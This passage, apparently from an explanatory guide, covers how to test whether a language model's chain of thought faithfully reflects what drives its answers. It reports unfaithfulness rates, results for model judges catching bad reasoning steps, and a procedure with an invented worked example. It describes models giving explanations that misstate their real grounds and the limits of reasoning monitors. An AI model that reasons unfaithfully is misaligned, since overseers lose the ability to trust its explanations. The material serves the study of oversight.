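The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may have quite different rates.

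For a typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs involved only inconsistent facts, such as two release dates for the same film, so differences in recall might explain them. In another 18%, the model used the same facts but changed its argument, which differences in recall can't explain.

This method works without access to a model's internals or edits to its reasoning, but it needs questions whose answers are clearly opposite. Arcuschin and colleagues removed ambiguous questions over several rounds, which lowered the range of rates from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%. In ethics or policy, ambiguity is harder to remove because people can reasonably defend either answer.

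An analyst can sometimes adapt the test by changing the order of the options. For example, the museum could ask which of two pictures better suits its collection, then ask again with the descriptions swapped. If the model always picks the picture described first and gives confident reasons each time, neither explanation deserves much trust. Choosing the same picture in both orders is less informative, because a model that always preferred the more expensive picture would also do this, even if its explanations mentioned only pigments and varnish. Arcuschin and colleagues likewise consider chains of thought more useful for discounting bad answers than for certifying good ones.

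### Can a model do the checking?

Having another language model judge the reasoning would take much less work than these tests. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, measured how well this works on 450 mathematical solutions in which people had marked every step correct. They rewrote one step in each solution so that it sounded plausible but didn't follow. They showed the judge models either the rewritten step with the steps before it, or the whole solution. They also showed them the original versions to measure how often the judges raised false alarms.

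| Judge | Caught the bad step when shown it | Flagged a good step | Found the bad step in a whole solution | Flagged a good solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

The judges did fairly well on single steps but raised many false alarms on whole solutions. o4-mini reported a problem somewhere in 94.2% of the solutions that contained a bad step, but if one solution in ten had an error, about four-fifths of its warnings would be false.

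The judges were also poor at noticing gaps. When Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the middle steps, the judges' completeness scores averaged between 2.9 and 3.3 out of 4. The reference average was 2.2, although the reference scores also came from GPT-4.1, which was given the deleted steps.

Mittal and Arike tested only mathematics, and one result suggests that judges may do worse on informal arguments. The bad steps that o4-mini missed contained fewer mathematical symbols than those it caught (a symbol density of 0.14, compared with 0.24). Symbols give a judge something definite to check, which a claim about varnish or fairness may not. Newer judges may be better, but someone would have to test them on informal arguments.

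Even a perfect reader could judge only the written argument, not whether the model used it. *C2-Faith* measures whether the argument's steps follow from one another and whether any are missing. Shen and colleagues compared eleven ways to detect unfaithful reasoning, including model judges, but scored them against the judgments of experts who had also seen only the text. A model judge can help find gaps and bad inferences, but it can't replace tests of what the original model used.

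### Reaching a verdict

A verdict should apply to one step or group of steps, in one chain of thought, with a stated prompt. An analyst can reach it in five stages:

1. **Set the threshold.** Decide in advance how large a change in the answers counts as load-bearing, for example 10 percentage points.
2. **Record the judgments about the argument.** Give the number of annotators who marked the step, and say whether the others made a mistake or had a defensible reading.
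3. **Record the test on the model.** Give the share of each answer before and after the change, the number of runs and a 95% interval for the difference. Include the results for harmless edits and for groups of steps.
4. **Record omissions separately.** List the outside influences tested, such as the director's opinion, and say whether the reasoning mentions them.
5. **Combine the results.** Place the step in the two-by-two table only if both kinds of evidence are clear enough.

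The next table shows an invented record for the adviser's note. The model advises against buying in 90% of 400 runs with the original note, and the analyst has 400 runs for each change. Five conservators judge whether the argument needs each step or group.

| Steps removed | Conservators who say the argument needs them | "Don't buy" after removal | Fall, with 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
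| 1 (handsome) | 0 of 5 | 62% | 28 points (22 to 34) | The advice depends on a remark that doesn't support it |
| 2 (specialist) | 4 of 5 | 84% | 6 points (1 to 11) | None, because the interval includes 10 |
| 3 and 4 (pigment) | 5 of 5 | 88% | 2 points (−2 to 6) | The advice doesn't depend on the pigment alone |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 5 of 5 | 45% | 45 points (39 to 51) | The advice depends on this evidence as a group |
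| 5 (dealer) | 2 of 5 | 70% | 20 points (15 to 25) | The advice depends on this step, but its value is disputed |

The model can use the pigment evidence when the specialist's verdict is missing. If it had used only the specialist, removing step 2 would have lowered the figure about as much as removing steps 2, 3 and 4 together, but removing step 2 lowered it much less. The pigment result alone might suggest instead that the model ignored the best evidence.

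The conservators disagree about step 5, and the verdict depends on which reading the analyst accepts. If the dealer's record is a good reason to be cautious, the model relied on a reason it gave. If the record is almost no evidence about this picture, the model gave it too much weight. When both readings are defensible and lead to different verdicts, the analyst should report both instead of taking a majority vote.

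If an analyst computes a 95% interval for each step's effect in a 200-step chain, about ten intervals would exclude zero by chance even if no step had any effect, so the analyst should repeat any surprising result with new runs. Tests also miss real effects, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's patching sometimes did. The analyst should also test something the answer certainly depends on. If the test misses that dependence, a null result for another step doesn't show that the step is unused.

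The analyst should return no verdict on faithfulness when:

- the interval includes the threshold and more runs aren't possible
- harmless edits change the answer about as often as the real one
- the answer stays the same, but nobody has tested the step together with others that could replace it
- the annotators can't agree on what the step means
- the provider shows only a summary of the model's reasoning, since editing a summary doesn't test the reasoning behind it.
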